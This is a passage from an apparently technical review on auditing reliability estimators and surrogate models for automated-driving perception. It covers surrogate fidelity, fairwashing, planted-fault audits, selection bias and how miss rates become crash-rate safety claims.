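| 33,400 | ±0.7 points | ±1.0 point |

A margin of one percentage point in all 20 conditions takes about 668,000 cases, and a margin of five points takes about 27,000. The developer can collect the same number in every condition and apply the operational profile afterwards, so that common conditions don't use up the testing budget.

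A surrogate's fidelity can differ between groups, though the evidence for this comes from outside driving. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted surrogates to black-box models on four tables of personal data, covering income, law exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than on average. Rebalancing the groups during training reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

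Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations such as sex and race together, because the samples would have been too small. Fog at dusk is a similar combination in driving data. If a surrogate disagrees with the original on all 100 frames of fog at dusk but agrees on 300 frames of fog in daylight and 900 of clear dusk, agreement is 75% for fog as a whole and 90% for dusk as a whole. An audit that checks fog and dusk only separately would miss the 0% agreement where they overlap.

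They also prove a small result that helps an auditor use a tree to judge how far R's score falls between two conditions. The error in S's estimate of that fall equals the difference between the average values of S − R in the two conditions. If S is too high by 0.01 on average in dry weather and by 0.06 in rain, the tree understates the effect of rain on R by 0.05. Absolute errors can't show this because they discard the sign of S − R.

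### Distill-and-Compare

Fidelity alone covers one side of the audit. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained a readable copy of the score and a readable model of the real outcomes, and compared the two. They developed the method for risk scores in policing, criminal justice and lending, where an auditor often has a table of past scores and outcomes but can't run the scoring model on new cases. The method works as follows:

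1. Collect cases with their features, the black box's score and the true outcome.
2. If the scores don't rise in a straight line with the observed log-odds of the outcome, transform them with a curve that never reverses their order.
3. Train a "mimic model" to predict the scores from the features.
4. Train an "outcome model" of the same type, on the same cases and features, to predict what really happened.
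5. For each feature, subtract its effect in the outcome model from its effect in the mimic model, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Test whether the data lack an important feature.

Both models are additive, meaning that each sums one curve per feature and, where needed, terms for pairs of features. The auditor can therefore subtract one model's curves from the other's. Tan and colleagues avoided decision trees because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

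The method was first tested on scores whose makeup was at least partly known. The mimic model exactly recovered the weights of a published formula that gave 3, 1 and 1 points for three features. For a Chicago police score, it gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to eight others in the data.

The next case was COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The mimic and outcome models agreed on the effect of previous offences but showed opposite effects for gender. They also differed for defendants aged 18 and 19, whom the mimic model rated as low risk even though the outcomes did not support this. Tan and colleagues suggest that the black box may have had few examples of some groups, for instance, or that its designers may have deliberately kept it simple there.

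The mimic model for COMPAS was a poor copy, with a typical error of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, and training on 3,000 more cases hardly helped. The likely reason is that COMPAS used information missing from the data.

The test for missing features checks whether the errors of the mimic and outcome models are positively correlated. If the black box uses a feature that is absent from the data and also predicts the outcome, both models should make larger errors on the same cases. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and for the other three scores it included zero or came very close to it.

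### The method applied to signs in rain

In perception, the mimic model is a surrogate of the estimator R, and the outcome model is a surrogate of the classifier C's errors. The difference between them shows where R departs from C's real performance under each condition. The table uses the 1,000 sign readings from the earlier example and assumes that R scores every reading in dry weather 0.99 and every reading in rain 0.95.

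| Condition | Readings | Read correctly | Real odds of a correct reading | R's score | Odds according to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 891 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |
| Rain | 100 | 80 | 4 to 1 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 |

Rain divides the odds of a correct reading by about 25 in the outcome model but only by about 5 in the mimic model, so R reacts to rain, but far too weakly. If the readings are independent, the 95% interval for the real factor is about 11 to 56. This excludes R's factor of 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

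Step 2 could hide R's overconfidence in rain, because a curve that turns a score of 0.95 into 0.80 would make the mimic and outcome models agree perfectly. Tan and colleagues could reasonably use such a curve because a risk score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability. But since a reliability score is meant to be a probability, the auditor should first compare the models without the transformation.

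Repeating the comparison with the transformation can still show that R fails to distinguish conditions in which C's accuracy differs. Suppose R also gives 0.95 to 100 small signs in dry weather, and C reads 95 of them correctly. The transformed score for both groups is then 0.875, midway between the real rates of 0.95 and 0.80, so a difference of 0.075 remains in each group.

The test for missing features would help if stickers on signs cause errors and R responds to them, but the data have no column for stickers. Both readable models would then be wrong on the same signs. If R ignores stickers, the mimic model doesn't need that column, and the test may find no correlation between the two models' errors. The test therefore can't detect causes of error that R has also missed, which may be the more dangerous ones.

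The test can also produce a false alarm. C makes more errors in rain than in dry weather, so whether it will be right or wrong is harder to predict in rain. If R's scores also fluctuate more in rain for an irrelevant reason, both models' errors will be larger there and the correlation will be positive. An auditor can reduce this problem by calculating the correlation within each weather condition.

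### Related work on perception

No published study appears to have applied Distill-and-Compare to a perception classifier, but several have built something like the outcome model. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* trained a fuzzy monitor on missed objects, without a second model for an estimator's scores. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) generated road scenes with the computer game GTA V, sorted them by whether an object detector was correct, and derived readable scene descriptions for each outcome. *CoPEM* (2022) also models perception errors by condition, but uses them to reproduce realistic misperception in simulated vehicles.

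Another group of studies explains the score for a single image. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) defines a classifier's competency as the probability that its output is correct for a given image. The score is the estimated probability that the output is correct if the image resembles the training data, multiplied by the estimated probability that the image does resemble the training data. If these estimates are 0.98 and 0.90, the score is 0.88. The uncertainty wrapper uses the same formula, because both methods assume that every output for an unfamiliar input is wrong.

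When the score is low, Pohland and Tomlin look for the part of the image responsible. They tried five methods:

- score small crops of the image separately;
- hide everything except one segment;
- alter one segment and see whether the score rises;
- calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel;
- hide a segment and measure how badly an autoencoder fills it in.

The sensitivity and autoencoder methods were the most promising, especially when the cause was something unfamiliar in the image. The researchers measured accuracy against regions that people had marked as absent from the training data. This shows whether a method finds unfamiliar objects, which is not quite the same as being faithful to the score. The autoencoder method rates a segment by how badly the network rebuilds it and never recalculates the score. It could therefore highlight a strange billboard that had no effect on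 the score. An auditor could check for this by altering the highlighted segment and measuring how much the score changes.

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) explains a low competency score by generating a similar image on which the classifier would have a high score. For a dark photograph of a sign, this might be a brighter version. The researchers tested five ways of generating such images on two datasets with six known causes of low competency, and three looked promising. Multimodal language models also described the cause much more accurately when they received the generated image along with the original. These methods may help an engineer investigate a particular failure, but an explanation of one image applies to very few others.

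### Surrogates with a guaranteed error

Some work on whole driving systems also attaches a probabilistic guarantee to the surrogate. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) studied LAV, a published driving system, in a simulator. Each scenario had parameters such as another car's speed and eight weather settings. They trained a neural network f to predict the smallest distance between the car LAV controlled and other road users during a run.

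The researchers then compared f with the simulator on K random settings and took the largest gap as λ. By the same calculation as for an error-free leaf, 688 independent runs are enough to say with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of all settings have a larger gap. The more general formula that Li and colleagues use is

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

where ε is the permitted share of exceptions and η is the risk that the guarantee is wrong. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, it requires 1,582 runs. Either calculation assumes that f was fixed before these runs, so an auditor should check that they are separate from the training runs.

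The last step is to prove that f − λ is at least the required distance, 0.1 metres, in every setting. If it is, then with 99.9% confidence the real system keeps that distance in at least 99% of settings. Li and colleagues could complete this proof for three of ten scenario variants. In one of the three, an emergency-braking variant, λ was 5.4 metres, so f had to predict a distance of at least 5.5 metres in every setting.

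The guarantee covers one scenario in one simulator, with settings drawn at random from the chosen ranges. It doesn't limit the size of the gap in the remaining 1% of cases, which may be concentrated in one part of those ranges. The weather settings included fog density and the height of the sun, so fog at dusk could make up the entire 1%. The surrogate is also a neural network with three layers of 100 units, so people can't tell how it works by inspecting it.

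Li and colleagues discarded some runs in which the car stopped in the road for no reason. In a scenario with a pedestrian ahead, removing one such run out of 3,000 reduced λ from 13.4 to 0.7 metres. Removing it is probably harmless for a 99% guarantee, since one case in 3,000 implies a true rate of at most 0.3% at 99.9% confidence. In a red-light scenario they found 26 such runs, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, above the 1% that the guarantee permits. Neither red-light variant passed the safety check anyway, but an auditor should always count discarded runs as exceptions.

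A statistical comparison without such a bound gives weaker evidence. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) replaced complete vehicle systems with polynomials that run 3.7 times as fast on average. In at least 97% of time steps, a t-test found no significant difference between the original and the surrogate in the probability of staying safe. The main example used 1,000 runs of the original and 10,000 of the surrogate, so if the vehicle stays safe in 90% of runs, the test would usually miss a true difference of one percentage point. The perception part of the surrogate also averages over lighting and other surroundings, so fidelity in poor light can't be measured separately.

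*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a readable surrogate for a neural network, a small state machine that reads a sequence of numbers and remembers a few of them for comparison. The procedure learns the machine from the network's answers and tests agreement on fresh samples. Where the two agree, it checks whether a small change to the input would flip the machine's answer. If so, it tries the same change on the network. If the network's answer also flips, the procedure has found a real weakness in the network; otherwise, it has to improve the machine. It accepts the machine only with a statistical guarantee for both agreement and stability. The experiments used artificial sequences and handwritten digits, so the method's value for driving is untested.

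An auditor could apply the simplest of these guarantees directly to S and R by scoring 688 independent images from the intended use with both and taking the largest gap between the two scores as λ. With 99.9% confidence, the gap is then no larger than λ on at least 99% of such images. Suppose λ is 0.06. When S outputs 0.93 for the blurred sign, R is probably between 0.87 and 0.99, so the auditor can't tell whether a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the reading. The auditor can tell from the tree's score only when it is at least 0.96 or below 0.84. To get the same guarantee for fog at dusk, the auditor would need 688 independent images of fog at dusk.

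## When a faithful surrogate still misleads

Suppose a developer gives an auditor the tree S and a test in which S and R made the same accept/reject decision on 98% of independent images. The tree looks sensible, with lower scores in rain, in the dark and for small signs. The developer then argues:

1. S agrees with R on the test images.
2. S relies on conditions that ought to matter, such as rain and darkness.
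3. Therefore R relies on those conditions too.
4. Therefore R's scores are right about C's errors, and will stay right on the road.

The two observations can be true while both conclusions are false. R may be wrong in a way that S copies, or its scores may have other causes. The developer may have measured errors only where C looked best, or picked a tree that gave unusually favorable results. Road conditions may also differ from those in the test images.

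### A good copy of a wrong score

Eshbaugh tested whether a surrogate that matches a neural network also predicts what the network was built to predict, in this case medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh fitted one linear model to the network's outputs, as a surrogate, and another directly to the real costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the direct linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67, so fitting the real costs directly produced a better readable model than fitting the network's outputs.

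The size of the loss is surprising, though. If both linear models come from a least-squares fit to the same cases, they differ only by a linear trend in the network's errors. That trend would have to account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, and the network leaves only 0.13 unexplained. A network this accurate would not normally have such an obvious trend in its errors, so part of the loss may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the surrogate.

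Fidelity doesn't show that R is right. That requires labelled images, so the safety claim rests on them, and the surrogate tree adds only an explanation. The auditor can also use Eshbaugh's comparison and grow a second tree, the same size as S, directly from C's errors. If that tree predicts errors on new images clearly better than S does, the rules in S are a poor guide to when C fails.

### The same score for different reasons

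In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open language model, which anyone can examine, can explain a closed one that outsiders can only query. Eleven models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. To measure agreement in output, they compared how strongly each model in a pair favoured "yes". To measure agreement in cause, they deleted one sentence at a time from the passages and compared how much each deletion shifted the two models' answers.

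Median agreement (squared correlation) was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of deletions. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because repeated measurements of the same effects agreed at 0.91 or better.

However, pooling all the questions inflated the figure for answers. Any two models that are mostly right will favour "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, which by itself produces a high correlation. Among questions whose true answer was "yes", the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions. Among those that both models also got right, deletions agreed better than answers, at 0.56 against 0.21. Mixing dry and rainy images can inflate the R² between S and R in the same way. The exact figures don't apply to S and R, because these language models were not trained to imitate each other.

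In the sign example, suppose every rainy test image is also dark. R lowers its score in the dark and ignores rain, but the tree S splits on rain. S and R agree on every test image. On a bright, rainy afternoon, S gives 0.80 and R gives 0.99, so the car accepts readings that someone looking at the tree would expect it to reject. An auditor can discover this by changing one condition at a time, for instance adding synthetic rain to bright images and comparing how far each score falls.

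This only works for conditions that somebody thinks of changing. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that test results alone cannot rule out a hidden difference, by constructing two models that differ only in their response to a feature absent from the test data. For example, two estimators might be identical except that one raises the score of any sign with a sticker to 0.99. If no test image contains a sticker, both produce the same scores on the test set, so their calibration, coverage and fidelity to any surrogate are identical there.

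Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a fault requires access to the model's internals, but their proof limits the auditor to samples from the test data. An auditor who can run R on new images can also photograph signs with stickers. Even with access to the internals, an auditor may still miss the fault. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention, an internal measure of which words a model draws on, was much the same across open language models (median agreement 0.90) but predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletions.

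### Picking the conditions that look best

A developer with a table of reliability by condition may decide to allow automated driving only in the conditions where the classifier does best. This is sensible, but the estimated error rates for those conditions will tend to be too low if they come from the same data the developer used to choose the conditions.

Suppose C misreads 5% of signs in every condition, and the developer tests 200 independent images in each. Chance alone will make the measured error rate lower in some conditions than in others. The table gives the average value of the lowest measured rate, calculated from the binomial distribution.

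| Conditions compared | True error rate | Average observed error rate of the best-looking condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.6% |

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this excess optimism a "selection tax". They study searches in fields such as chemistry, where a model picks promising designs because real experiments are expensive. If the model's errors average zero and have roughly normal tails with spread σ, choosing the best of N candidates adds at most 2σ√(ln N) to the expected optimism. With 200 images per condition, σ is about 1.5 percentage points, so the limit for 20 conditions is 5.3 points. The excess in the table is 2.6 points. Testing the chosen condition on 200 new images removes the bias and will reveal about ten errors.

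The problem also arises when a system uses the scores to choose among candidates. Suppose R badly overrates 1% of candidates. An auditor who labels a random sample will find that about 1% of it is overrated and may be satisfied. But if the overrated candidates get the highest scores, a system that picks the top scorer from each group of 20 will pick an overrated one about 18% of the time, because that is how often a group contains at least one.

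Ma and Zhao's selection-aware audit therefore imitates the way people will use the model:

1. Draw a random group of candidates, as large as the groups in actual use.
2. Let the model choose its winner.
3. Find the true value of the winner only.
4. Repeat with new groups, and count how often the winner was overrated.

If none of 59 winners is overrated, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all winners are overrated. With random sampling, the auditor would have to show that at most about 0.25% of all candidates are overrated, which takes about 1,200 error-free checks. The advantage over random sampling disappears if the auditor also wants to know whether the model passed over a much better candidate. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit then needs a number of checks that grows with N. In their tests on three design tasks, the audit's results had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94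 with the quality of the model's choices after 120 rounds, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33.

The same lesson applies to a runtime monitor, although it usually accepts every reading above a threshold instead of choosing the best one. The auditor should label a random sample of the accepted readings, because those are the ones the car acts on. Auditing the choice of driving conditions requires more labelling, because it takes hundreds of labelled images to measure each chosen condition's true error rate.

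Ma and Zhao add a rule that predictions may help decide what to test, but only true evaluations may count as evidence. They construct a case in which a procedure that treats predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate every time, without running any real tests. A fleet operator would break this rule by automatically labelling readings as correct when R exceeds 0.99, then using those labels to audit R.

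### When the data change

Eshbaugh's second experiment shows that fidelity and accuracy can change independently. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house values using homes from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on homes from the lowest and highest 10%. Errors in the table are root-mean-square, so lower is better.

| Homes tested | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
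|---|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest incomes | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell by more than half for the lowest incomes, although the network was nearly as accurate there as before. It stayed the same for the highest incomes, even though the network's error rose by almost 80%. An auditor who monitored only fidelity would have flagged the lowest incomes and missed the larger loss of accuracy at the highest.

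Coverage guarantees, such as the 90% from conformal prediction, also depend on the data. If a share t of the images moves from one condition to another, coverage and the agreement rate between S and R can each fall by at most t. In the town where rain affects four signs in ten instead of one in ten, t is 0.3, so coverage of 90% could drop as low as 60%, and agreement of 98% as low as 68%.

Reweighting separate figures for rain and dry weather solves this problem, as long as each condition looks the same as before. It doesn't work for images unlike any in the test data, because there are no figures for them.

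Shakhovska and colleagues report that guarantees about predictions failed under drift, while scarce data or model compression made explanations less faithful. Compression could matter in a vehicle with limited computing power, so the auditor should measure fidelity against the version of R that runs in the car.

### Choosing a flattering tree

Many trees can match R about equally well, and a developer can show the auditor the one that looks best. The main evidence comes from research on fairness, where this practice is called fairwashing. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) started with a model that predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. It placed men and women in the high-income group at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers found a short list of readable rules that agreed with the model on 91% of people but had a gap of less than 6 points.

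*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended this to four datasets and several kinds of model. Surrogates built to look fair showed less than half of the real unfairness, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the four datasets. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data was not used to build the surrogate, so a test on fresh data would rarely expose the manipulation. One surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of cases, and with three other models on 93% to 95%.

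The same freedom probably exists with reliability scores, although these experiments used only tables of personal data. Suppose R gives small signs in rain a score of 0.95, C reads 80% of them correctly, and they make up 1% of the test images. A tree that shows 0.80 for these signs loses only one percentage point of agreement, and the score looks suitably cautious. A reader will conclude that the monitor rejects these readings, but the car accepts them.

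*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can be a warning sign. But every imperfect surrogate has some such differences, and no known method can rule out manipulation in general.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much room for choice the developer had. An auditor could search for trees about as faithful as the submitted one and record the lowest and highest scores they give to small signs in rain. If the scores range from 0.80 to 0.95, the submitted tree is weak evidence about R in that condition. If they range from 0.94 to 0.96, the developer had little room to mislead.

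An auditor with access to the estimator R can more easily run it on images of small signs in rain and average the scores. The danger is therefore greatest when an inspector receives the tree but not R.

### Planting faults to test the audit

An audit can itself be tested by putting a known fault into a copy of a model and checking whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with eight models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. They made three faulty copies of each:

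- one that underestimates the risk for a subgroup, so that a risk of 50% appears as 27%;
- one that reverses the effect of an established risk factor;
- one with a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor, a large language model called GPT-6 Astra, could query the models but not look inside them. It had to write a readable surrogate and list any problems. It found the fault in 23 of the 24 faulty models, missing only the smallest reversal. A script the researchers wrote for these three kinds of fault found all 24. Because the faults were large and the instructions named the three kinds, the result is weak evidence that the auditor would find faults nobody expects.

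False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems the researchers could check, 60% failed. Most of these were real but small, though 15% of the 1,089 were not found in the model at all. The auditor also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on the models without planted faults.

In the experiment, the surrogates matched the models with an average R² of 0.976, but they needed a median of 128 terms, which made them hardly readable. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted faults. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. Some of the others may be real but too weak to confirm. Still, much of what the models had learned was probably noise, which a faithful surrogate also reproduces.

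A test that uses a planted fault can also mislead if the fault is not what its designers think it is. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained each classifier to recognise one known skin feature, then tested whether an audit could identify that feature. The audit generates skin images, varies one feature at a time and measures the classifier's response.

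The control test failed at first. One classifier was meant to recognise a blue-whitish veil, but its two groups of training images hardly differed in veil and differed much more in visible blood vessels. The audit's strong response to vessels was therefore probably correct, and the control was at fault. Once the groups were matched on all other features, the audit identified the right feature in 16 of 16 classifiers. TCAV, an established method that uses a classifier's internal values, did so in 11.

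The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to find. The audit still produced statistically significant responses for these classifiers. The responses differed from the real ones only in their size relative to the normal variation in each classifier's output. An auditor who plants faults should therefore also include some models without planted faults.

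### A planted cue in a steering model

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, ran a related test on driving perception, though not on a reliability estimator. They wanted to know whether a model relies on the same parts of an image in simulation as in reality. Near one corner of the image, they added a small patch whose brightness encoded the steering angle. They trained one copy of a steering model to rely on the patch, while a second copy had to keep using the road.

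On 60 new images, both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original model's. As a diagnostic, the researchers then looked for a small change to each image that would alter the steering. The concentration of these changes on the patch was 3.5 times the level expected by chance for the copy that relied on the patch, and 0.7 times that level for the copy that used the road.

The same construction did not work for the models that mark lane lines and drivable areas. Even for steering, two ways of measuring which parts of the image matter barely correlated with each other (0.13). So although the diagnostic can reveal a planted cue that output agreement misses, its measurements should be interpreted cautiously.

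To apply the idea to the sign example, one team could raise R's score by 0.15 for small signs in rain, and another team, unaware of the change, could grow S and examine it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 training images show such signs and every leaf must contain at least 200 images. Any leaf with these signs then also contains at least 100 other images, so the fault can raise a leaf's average score by at most 0.075. Planting faults of several sizes would show how large a fault has to be before someone notices it in the tree.

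### Using a readable model from the start

Some of these problems exist only because S and R are different models. Shakhovska and colleagues mention calls to use inherently readable models for the most serious decisions, because explanations of opaque models are fragile. In the sign example, the developer would replace R with a tree that predicts C's errors. The developer then could not show the auditor a better-looking tree than the one in the car. C would still be a neural network, however, and the tree could still be wrong about C's errors, look too good in hand-picked conditions or fail when the data change, so it would need the same labelled tests as R.

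The main argument against this is that a tree may miss errors that an opaque estimator catches. In the traffic sign study, the tree accounted for only about 10% of the variation between right and wrong readings. In the runway study, the only monitor that clearly beat chance used the detector's internal values. Eshbaugh's insurance data support both sides because the direct linear model predicted costs better than the surrogate, but the network outperformed both.

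A developer can test whether the opaque estimator is worth keeping for a particular classifier by running it and the tree on the same labelled images, with thresholds set so that both reject the same share of readings. If the opaque estimator catches no more errors than the tree, there is little reason to keep it, but if it catches many more, replacing it with the tree would let more misread signs through.

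The car could also use both and accept a reading only if the tree and R each score it above the threshold. The tree would set a readable limit on what the car accepts, and R could only reject more. But the error bounds in the tree's leaves would not automatically hold for the remaining readings. If 1% of a leaf's readings are wrong and R rejects half of the leaf's readings, all of them correct, 2% of the rest are wrong. The developer would therefore have to test the combination on labelled images as well.

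## From an audit result to a safety claim

An audit might establish that 1% of the sign readings a monitor accepts are wrong in dry weather and 5% are wrong in rain. A safety case needs a claim about harm, such as how many crashes these errors will cause in a million hours of driving. Deriving that claim from the error rates requires information that no test of the classifier provides, because most wrong readings are harmless, but a few cause serious harm.

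### From misperceptions to crashes

Salay and colleagues developed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for the part of a safety argument that connects one perception component's test results to the claims about the whole vehicle. Its top claim is that the probability of the component's misperceptions causing a crash is below a set limit, assuming everything else in the car works as designed.

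The template divides this claim by hazardous misperception pattern. Each pattern pairs a driving situation in which a wrong action would cause a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead to that action. For example, the situation might be a stopped car ahead, and the sequence might be missing it for so long that the automated car interrupts its braking. The crash rate for each pattern is a product:

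crash rate = exposure × pattern rate × crash probability

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The pattern rate is the probability that the component produces such a sequence in that situation, and the crash probability is the probability that the sequence ends in a crash. The developer must also show that misperceptions can't cause a crash in this situation unless the sequence occurs, because the product of these three terms doesn't include crashes that happen without it.

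Audit results by driving condition affect the safety claim through the pattern rate, which is a weighted average over conditions such as rain or crowded streets. Each condition's weight is its share within the situation, which can differ from its share in driving as a whole. For instance, rain is more common than usual when the road is slippery.

The total crash rate is the sum of the rates for all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that fit none of them. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance on an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But the list is based on crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

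### Fourteen missed scans

Salay and colleagues analyzed one pattern, a stopped car ahead, for a detector that finds cars in laser scans. The automated car drives at up to 40 km/h and takes ten scans a second. They concluded from physics and simulation that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five scans, is enough to cause a collision. A tracker, which follows objects from scan to scan, keeps a car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a collision takes at least 14 misses.

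The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 scans. As a cautious simplification, the calculation treats any approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are not consecutive. It also assumes that misses are independent. The "crowded" row covers scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| Scenes | Largest plausible share | Scans tested | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with 99% margin | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 |
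|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 4.3% | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the resulting crash rate, even though the detector did slightly better in them. Their share is high because testing only 67 scans leaves a wide margin of error, so collecting more test data might be a cheaper way to lower the calculated rate than improving the detector.

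The margin should probably be wider still, because it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for three misses in 67 scans. An exact binomial bound is about 15%, and using it raises the chance of 14 or more misses from 0.2% to nearly 4%.

Salay and colleagues put an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the crash rate per scan. The car takes 36,000 scans an hour, so this limit allows one crash every 126 hours. The exact binomial bound would allow one every eight hours. An auditor should convert per-scan rates to rates per hour or kilometre before judging them.

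### Eighteen collisions an hour

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same template to its camera-based detector and fuzzy rules. It gives a miss rate of 0.232 and assumes that a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which it rounds to 0.0022 encounters per image, or about 79 an hour. It also assumes that every miss leads to a crash. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per image, or about 18 an hour.

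A car this unsafe could not go on the road, but the figure does not account for the tracker, which the paper describes in the same terms as Salay and colleagues do. If a collision instead requires 14 successive misses, and misses are independent, the probability of missing all 14 images in a run is 0.232¹⁴, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. With 79 stopped cars an hour, this gives about one collision in 10 million hours.

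The second figure is about 180 million times lower than the first, with the same detector and the same miss rate. Small changes in the definition also change the rate. If the run of 14 misses can start anywhere in an approach of 55 images, the rate is one collision in about 300,000 hours. If the 14 misses do not have to be consecutive, as in the calculation by Salay and colleagues, about 40% of approaches qualify, and the rate is 31 collisions an hour.

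Neither assumption holds. A single miss lasts a tenth of a second, and the tracker bridges it, so most misses don't cause a crash. Misses also aren't independent, because whatever hid the car in one image, such as dirt on the lens, will often hide it in the next. Salay and colleagues concede that independence fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

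In a simple model where each miss is followed by another with probability q, the chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.232 × q¹³, so it depends strongly on q.

| q | Chance of 14 misses in a row | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.232 (independent) | 0.00000013% | one in 10 million hours |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | one in 450 hours |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | one in 6 hours |
| 0.9 | 6% | 5 an hour |
| 1 (a miss never ends) | 23% | 18 an hour |

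Even this model is too simple, because q probably differs between cars. Suppose the detector always misses one stopped car in 1,000, perhaps because of its shape. These cars alone would cause a collision about every 13 hours, but they would raise the overall miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to show up in any audit of single images.

It is also unclear what the 0.232 measures. The formula requires the miss rate among images that show a stopped car ahead, which is why Salay and colleagues tested only scans with a car ahead. In the study's own monitor experiment, about 0.5% of the images contained a hazardous miss, but that percentage can't replace the 0.232 either, because it is a share of all images, including those with no stopped car ahead.

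### Recording runs of misses

Continuous recordings of approaches to stopped cars would settle the question. The recordings must include the outputs of both the detector and the tracker, and someone has to mark the stopped car in every image. The analysis should count approaches and record the longest run of misses in each.

Such data could quickly refute the assumption that misses are independent. With independent misses at a rate of 0.232, a run of nine or more consecutive misses would occur in only about 7 of 100,000 approaches. If such runs occurred in three of the first 1,000 approaches, the developer would have to abandon the figure of one collision in 10 million hours.

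Proving a low figure takes far longer. If 30,000 independent approaches contain no run of 14, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches has one. Those 30,000 approaches take about 380 hours of driving if there is a stopped car every 500 metres, and the result supports a claim of at most one collision in 126 hours. Supporting a claim of at most one in 10 million hours this way would take about 29 million hours of driving. A developer would therefore need other evidence, such as evidence that a radar also detects stopped cars and rarely misses the same ones as the camera.

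### Test evidence and runtime evidence in one sum

A monitor should make the car safer, so a developer will want credit for it in the safety case. Kläs and colleagues show how to give it in their stop sign example, where the recogniser may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. In simplified form, the condition is

p × (1 − d) × (1 − s) + s × (1 − g) ≤ 0.002

Here p is the miss rate in tests and d is the share of misses that the monitor catches. As in the uncertainty wrapper, s is the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, where the calculation assumes that every output is wrong. The car detects a share g of out-of-scope cases, for example by GPS.

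In the example, s is 0.05%. The monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, so d is at least 0.30 at 99.99% confidence. Half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad, and GPS detects 99% of those, so g is 0.495. The table shows the highest miss rate the recogniser may have in tests as each piece of evidence is added.

| Evidence included | All labels correct | One label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
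| Plus time outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus a monitor that catches 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus GPS | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With the monitor and GPS in place, the recogniser can have a higher miss rate than the original target. A recogniser that fails that target by itself could therefore pass as part of a larger system.

An auditor should compare this monitor with random rejection, as in the runway study. Rejecting 42.5% of all images at random would also catch about 85 of 200 misses, and the formula would give it the same credit.

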